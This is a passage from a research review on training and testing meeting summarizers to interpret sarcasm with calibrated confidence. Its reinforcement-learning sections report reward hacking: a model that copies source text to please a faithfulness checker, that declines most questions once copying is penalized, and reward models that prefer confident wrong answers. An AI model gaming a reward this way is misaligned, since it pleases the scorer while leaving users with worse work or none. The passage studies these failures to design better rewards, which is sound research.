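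ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which a system would get by picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. A human volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7%. Yet their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.105 and 0.103, so the volunteer's more realistic confidence made up for the extra mistakes. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics and word recall, so a developer can't assume that a model with a good score here is equally well calibrated about sarcasm.

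### Why a good test result can mean mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 80% of ironic remarks and wrongly flags 10% of sincere ones. How much readers can trust its flags depends on the base rate, which is how common irony is. The table applies the detector to 10,000 remarks.

| Share of remarks that are ironic | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
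| 50% (a balanced test) | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 8% | 640 | 920 | 41% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |

The detector is equally skilled in every row. Only the base rate differs.

The 8% comes from *Irony in talk among friends* (Gibbs, 2000). Gibbs recorded 62 ten-minute conversations between college students and their friends and found irony in 8% of the turns. He counted jokes, exaggeration and understatement as well as sarcasm, and friends probably joke more than colleagues in a budget meeting.

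In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) identified sarcastic Reddit comments by the "/s" that users add to mark sarcasm. About 0.25% of the comments in their collection had this mark. But when they checked 500 unmarked comments by hand, about 2% were clearly sarcastic, so the real rate of sarcasm is probably slightly above 2%. Nobody seems to have measured the rate in work meetings.

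Several of the sarcasm collections that Khodak and colleagues list are about half sarcastic, like the comedy clips that Chen and colleagues used. Khodak and colleagues also built a balanced test from their own data, which later researchers still use. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) reports 83% accuracy on the test's political comments, about the same as an average person. A company can't use that result to predict how many false alarms to expect in its meetings, where the share of sarcastic remarks may be very different.

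Balanced tests are useful for comparing systems because they need fewer examples to measure how well a system catches irony. But developers should report the two error rates separately so buyers can work out the results for their own meetings. The detector above would have to flag only about one sincere remark in 500 for 89% of its alarms to be correct when 2% of remarks are ironic. A test with 100 sincere remarks can't establish a rate that low. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 sincere remarks, even if the detector flagged none of them.

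The Brier score needs similar care. If 2% of remarks are ironic, a system that gives every remark a 2% chance of being ironic scores about 0.02. That looks excellent, although the system can't tell ironic remarks from the rest. A developer should therefore compare a system's score with the score from always giving the base rate.

### A test for interpretive claims

Most parts of a suitable test exist in published work, but nobody seems to have combined them for meeting records. The design proposed below uses those parts and adds some new ones.

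A test should include sincere and ironic versions of the same words and give credit only when the system gets both right. Guessing would then score 25% instead of 50%. *(RSA)²* did something similar with written contexts. *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children* used speech, recording identical sentences as deadpan irony, exaggerated irony and sincere praise. To check that the tone was clear, 35 adults rated the recordings from 1 (definitely ironic) to 5 (definitely not ironic). The two ironic versions averaged about 2.1 and the sincere one 4.6.

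A test of interpretation needs speakers who know what they meant, so synthetic voices are a weaker substitute. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) generated 24 sentences in eight styles each and played them to 66 people and to Qwen3-Omni. People rated loud versions as more sarcastic, while the model responded mainly to slow speech. But listeners agreed with one another very little, and no speaker had meant anything by the sentences, so there was no correct answer to test against.

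**Researchers can check a system's interpretations against labels from the speakers.** For *iSarcasm*, by Oprea and Magdy, Twitter users labeled their own tweets, explained each sarcastic one and reworded it sincerely. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the author had accused them of lying about their travel plans, which no outside reader could have known. When other people labeled the tweets, their labels matched the writers' with an F1 score of only 0.62. The best existing detector scored 0.36.

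The sincere rewordings would be especially useful for testing summaries, because a checker could compare "Dana objected to the lack of testing" with Dana's own plain version. In a meeting test, researchers should ask speakers for these rewordings privately on the same day, before they read any summary and before a remark causes trouble. The test should also cover several kinds of meeting. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) warns that detectors trained on a single dataset, with its own style of sarcasm, may fail on others.

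**The proposal here is to score quotations and interpretive claims separately.** Software can check a quotation by comparing it with a corrected transcript, while checking an interpretive claim requires the speaker's label and a Brier score. If a summary has 19 correct quotations and one false claim about what Dana meant, a combined score of 95% hides the fact that its only interpretive claim was wrong. The test should also count the hints and ironic remarks that the summary failed to interpret, or a system could get a perfect score by never interpreting.

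Evaluators can check a system's interpretations by counting the misreadings it repairs and the ones it introduces. Kudryavtsev and colleagues did this for corrected transcripts, and the same method would work for meaning, with a literal summary as the starting point. Chen and colleagues' Mandarin results show why both counts matter. When Qwen3-Omni had the audio as well as the transcript, missed sarcasm fell by 9.7 percentage points as a share of all clips and false alarms rose by 8.6 points, a small improvement overall. But if only 20 of 1,000 remarks were sarcastic, the same error rates would mean about 4 fewer misses and 168 more false alarms.

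**Results should be reported by dialect and speaker group.** An overall false alarm rate of about 1% could mean 0.5% for most speakers and 6% for a tenth of them, whose colleagues would repeatedly read that they had been sarcastic when they had not. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a dataset that already supports part of this breakdown. The dataset, MultiPICo, contains 18,778 online exchanges in 9 languages and 25 regional varieties, labeled for irony by 506 people balanced by gender and nationality. An equivalent for meetings would need enough recorded speakers from each group to measure false alarms. Those speakers would also need to label their own remarks, since outsiders may misjudge an unfamiliar dialect, as the Philadelphia court reporters did.

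**One check is whether each interpretation links to the words it is based on.** Britain's Minute tool already cites the transcript, and Ferracane and colleagues had their annotators mark the lines of dialogue that contradicted a summary. Software can confirm that a link leads to real words by the right speaker, but it is harder to tell whether those words support the interpretation. One proposed test is to show people only the linked passage and ask what the speaker meant. A link from "Lee did not commit to reviewing the specs" to "I'm away from Wednesday" would probably fail this test unless it also included the manager's request.

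## How can a model be trained to interpret with the right confidence?

A summarizer should write "Dana objected" when the objection is clear and hedge when it isn't. To train it to do this, a developer needs examples of both cases and a way to score the model's output. No one appears to have published work on training a summarizer to give calibrated probabilities for what speakers meant, so a developer would have to adapt methods from other tasks, such as detecting stress, predicting how people rate sarcasm, and answering factual questions.

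### Making recordings whose meaning depends on the voice

Recordings of real speech rarely come with a note of what the speaker meant. Yosha and colleagues, who built the StressTest benchmark, therefore generated a training set called Stress-17k:

1. GPT-4o writes a sentence whose meaning depends on which words the speaker stresses, and describes two meanings.
2. A speech synthesizer reads the sentence with each stress pattern, guided by asterisks around the stressed words. Each pattern gets two recordings, so a sentence yields four.
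3. The stress detector WhiStress filters out recordings with the stress in the wrong place. About 4,500 of some 17,000 recordings pass.
4. The model trains on four tasks: finding the stressed words, choosing the right meaning, explaining the meaning before choosing, and writing out the sentence with its stress marked before choosing.

Yosha and colleagues trained first on all the recordings, including the rejected ones, and then on only the filtered set. This gave a better balance between finding stress and interpreting it than training on either set alone.

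The base model, Qwen2Audio-7B-Instruct, scored 53.2% on StressTest, barely above guessing, and 86.2% after training. On a second test, with recordings of four other people, its score rose from 51.4% to 87.6%. Both tests used human voices, so some of what the model learned from synthetic speech carried over to real speech. It also transcribed speech as well as before, because the training included ordinary transcription.

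A model trained on synthetic voices may still miss a lot. The synthesizer often stressed the wrong word or none, and a filter that keeps only the stress a detector recognizes may remove subtle examples. The second test used only emotionally neutral recordings. The trained model's F1 score for finding stressed words was 80.6% on those recordings, but 59.1% on another selection from the same collection. Yosha and colleagues worked only in English and didn't test conversations.

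Sarcasm would be harder to synthesize than stress. An asterisk can mark the word to emphasize, but no mark can specify how Dana would say "Oh, sure" to a manager who knows Dana well. A synthesizer set to sound sarcastic produces a stereotype, and training on stereotypes could make a model even more likely to mistake a colleague's excitement for mockery.

### Training on how listeners disagree

Suppose ten people listen to Sam say "Well, that's great news", and six hear sarcasm. Most training sets would keep only the majority's answer and label the remark sarcastic. A developer can instead keep the split as a "soft label", so the target for Sam's remark is 60% sarcastic and 40% sincere.

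A common training objective, cross-entropy, shows what difference this makes. Here t is the target, p is the model's probability of sarcasm, and training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller:

loss = −[t × ln(p) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

| Model's probability of sarcasm | Loss with the majority label (t = 1) | Loss with the split (t = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
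| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The majority label pushes the model toward certainty, although four of the ten listeners disagreed. With the split, the loss is lowest at 60%.

*Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba sarcasm dataset, calculates its soft labels this way from three people's votes. All three agreed on 83.9% of the items, so soft labels change the training target for only about one item in six, but a summarizer most needs to learn to be less confident on those items.

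Leonardelli and colleagues organized a 2025 competition that tested several ways to predict such splits. Teams could predict the spread of judgments directly or predict how each annotator would respond. The three best teams overall predicted individual responses first and then combined them.

Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They started with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and trained it first on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary, then on the competition's data. To predict how someone would judge a new remark, they put as many of that person's earlier ratings as would fit into the prompt, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm.

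They also tested the model with the prompt alone. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual spread of judgments, so lower is better.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the most common spread | 0.518 | 1.17 |
| Prompt with earlier ratings, no added training | 0.507 | 0.959 |
| Added training, but only one earlier rating in the prompt | 0.448 | 0.851 |
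| Added training and many earlier ratings | 0.422 | 0.746 |

Prompting alone was barely better than the baseline on irony, though it helped more on sarcasm. The full system still misjudged the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of this error is unavoidable, because five or so annotators are a small sample.

*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that a reasoning model, used without further training, did slightly better when prompted to consider diverse perspectives. Its sarcasm score was 0.928. It predicted individual annotators' irony labels wrongly 41% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most frequent label.

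A meeting tool couldn't copy the winning method directly, because every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, while a company rarely has dozens of sarcasm ratings from each employee. But the system that tied for first place on irony used no information about individual annotators.

Methods that need less training may achieve much of the same benefit. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compared several on ratings of cyberbullying. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, closed half the gap between those probabilities and the spread of the annotators' ratings, without using the spread. A small correction fitted to the spread closed most of the rest, and full training on the spread added little.

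A soft label still records how listeners interpreted the remark, not what Sam meant. A model trained on the split among listeners can learn when to warn readers that a remark is open to two readings. It also needs speakers' own ratings to learn how likely Sam was to be sarcastic, and the competition's sarcasm data includes them.

### When a reward for faithfulness teaches copying

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a reference summary for every example. The model writes several summaries of the same meeting, a scoring program gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns depends heavily on what the program rewards.

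Rewarding a model for the share of its sentences that the source supports can encourage it to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried this reward in *Copying Is Not Grounding* with models that answer questions from a set of passages. The sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was the easiest way to earn more reward.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Sentences the checker accepts | Text copied | Average length | Questions declined |
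|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% |
| Reward for faithfulness | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% |

The score in the second row is nearly perfect, but the answers got worse. The model's score for including the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions and filled many of its other answers with empty statements.

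Pham and colleagues' solution is to score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question did, and the passages support it. With this scoring, across four models and five collections of questions, the share of model-written sentences that were unsupported typically fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

This method hasn't been applied to meeting notes, and its results there would still depend on the checker. If the checker were strictly literal, the summarizer would learn to leave out Dana's objection or to write that Dana said "Oh, sure".

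In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a vendor's research team, Augnito Research, had an AI judge check notes from 100 medical consultations. When the judge had to reject anything the transcript didn't explicitly state, it labeled an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinations, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. A judge with medical reference data and permission to accept reasonable inferences labeled 9.1%. The team warns that training a model on the strict standard would suppress inferences that doctors need, but it didn't train one to test this.

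The lenient judge accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" in the notes of a patient who described burning stomach pain and took antacids, even if the doctor never named that diagnosis, so a scribe trained on this standard would learn to diagnose. Similar averages also don't prove that the judge and the annotators objected to the same claims. For meeting notes, a better reward would accept an inference about what a speaker meant only if the summary marks it as an interpretation.

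### When a reward for preference teaches smooth stories

Developers can also train a model on people's preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. But a person who compares two summaries without checking them against the meeting can judge style more easily than accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) notes that preference datasets often fail to account for factual errors, even when annotators are told to consider them.

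Reward models can also penalize honest doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A summarizer trained with such a reward would earn a higher reward for writing "Sam welcomed the delay" than for admitting that Sam's meaning was unclear.

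When an AI supplies the preferences, the bias can instead favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V had rated descriptions of images. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. A model that learns from such data may hedge everything, which is no more useful than never hedging.

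Rewarding usefulness alone can also fail to discourage invention. *MaxIM* (2026) argues mathematically that if a reader needs only a small piece of information, a summary can supply it in a few words and fill the remaining space with fluent, made-up text without losing any reward. If the reward depends only on whether the manager learns that the launch is delayed, a made-up account of how the team reached agreement would score as well as a true one.

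Ye and colleagues train models without human ratings. They generate pairs of similarly worded summaries, score them with two imperfect measures of factual consistency, and train only on pairs in which the same summary scores higher on both. This improved consistency in four models of different ages and sizes. But "Dana agreed" could easily score higher on two literal measures, and the filter wouldn't remove that shared error.

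*Beyond Overlap Metrics* comes closest to training a summarizer to interpret. Its scoring guide, which gives 30% of the marks for implied attitudes such as sarcasm, is also part of a training reward. A small model is first trained on a larger model's written reasoning about each dialogue, then with a reward that combines the guide's marks with similarity to a human summary and suitable length. On short English chats, adding the guide's marks raised faithfulness from 0.685 to 0.835 and a preference score from 0.488 to 0.668.

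These results are encouraging, but AI models produced both scores, and no separate test checked whether the summaries got sarcasm right. The human-written summaries scored only 0.755 for faithfulness. Their writers may have made more mistakes than the model, or the checker may have marked down fair inferences. The training also didn't teach the model to indicate its confidence.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

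A reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose that speakers confirm they were sarcastic in 60% of cases like Sam's. A model that answers "sarcastic" can expect these rewards:

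| Stated confidence | Average reward for correctness alone | Average reward with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, and bluffing loses nearly half of that reward. The model also has no reason to choose a less likely answer, because its average reward for an honestly stated chance p is p². Answering "sarcastic" with an honest 60% therefore earns 0.36 on average, while answering "sincere" with an honest 40% earns only 0.16.

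Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If Damani and colleagues had subtracted the logarithmic loss instead, answering "sarcastic" with an honest confidence of 60% would earn about −0.07 on average. An absurd answer, such as "Sam was ordering lunch", with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so training would favor the absurd answer over the probable one.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from which they had removed some of the necessary information. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with theirs. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

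The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21, less than half the ordinary method's 0.46 but still large. A summarizer trained on trivia questions could therefore still be badly calibrated about Sam, and would need practice on real remarks.

This kind of practice requires correct answers. A program can check a trivia answer automatically, but a developer would have to ask Sam about the remark. *LoVeC* (2025) extends training for stated confidence to longer texts, which are closer to what a summarizer writes, but it covers only factual claims.

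Teaching a model to reason by rewarding single correct answers can also make it worse at predicting where people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found this effect when they compared 60 set-ups on three tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* A developer who improves a summarizer's reasoning should check afterwards that it still recognizes ambiguous remarks.

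### Keeping the words, the readings and the evidence apart

A model can state its doubt only if its output has room for it. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence. A summarizer could use the same format to prepare an entry like this one, before it writes any prose:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
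| Words | Sam: "Well, that's great news." |
| What came before | The manager announced that the launch was delayed. |
| First reading | Sarcastic complaint about the delay, 60% |
| Second reading | Relief about the delay, 40% |
| Source | Links to both remarks in the transcript and the recording |

Ordinary software can copy the words from the transcript, so the model can't misquote them. Training can then reward the model's interpretations separately, which removes the incentive to copy words instead of interpreting them.

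Puri and colleagues tested the format on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. After training with rewards for both correctness and confidence, Qwen3-8B listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in each set of three. A version trained to give one answer, then prompted to give three, averaged 0.49. But with the new training, the first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained and prompted to give a single answer. A summarizer trained this way might likewise become better at listing what Sam could have meant but worse at picking the most likely meaning.

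*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a model that first writes a table of clinical facts, each with a short excerpt from the conversation, and then writes the medical note. The later reward-based training scores only the note, so it doesn't penalize the model for attaching an excerpt that doesn't support its fact. A reward for meeting notes should also depend on whether the linked excerpts support the interpretation.

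### Teaching a model to hold back or ask

Rewards can also teach a model when not to interpret. Suppose a correct reading earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and leaving the meaning open earns 0. If a reading has probability p of being correct, stating it earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 80%. Sam's remark has a 60% chance of being sarcastic, so stating that it was would lose 1 point on average, and the model should leave the meaning open.

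That penalty fixes the threshold during training, but casual notes and legal minutes need different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state its confidence and lets the user set the threshold after training. It shows that averaging the reward over all thresholds with equal weight gives the same kind of reward that Damani and colleagues use. A company could therefore train one summarizer and decide for each type of record when the summarizer should quote a remark with a note.

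A model can also hold back too much, as the one that declined 64.5% of questions did, and hedging the wrong statements can mislead readers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged statements from an AI partner. When researchers hedged exactly the statements that were wrong, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and people accepted the correct ones about as often as before. When the system placed the hedges using its own uncertainty, acceptance of the correct statements it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in that second comparison weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that a poorly calibrated summarizer could make readers doubt what it got right.

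Asking the speaker would often be better than leaving the meaning open, but there seems to be no published work on training a summarizer to do this. A developer could extend the same reward by adding a small penalty for each question and giving the summarizer credit if the answer settles the meaning. The summarizer would then ask when it was unsure and the answer mattered enough to justify the interruption.

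The training would need thousands of practice conversations, so another model would probably have to play Sam, with a hidden instruction about what Sam meant. But simulated speakers might be too helpful. A real colleague may be busy, embarrassed by the question or unwilling to admit to the sarcasm, and a summarizer trained only with a cooperative Sam may accept the first answer too readily.
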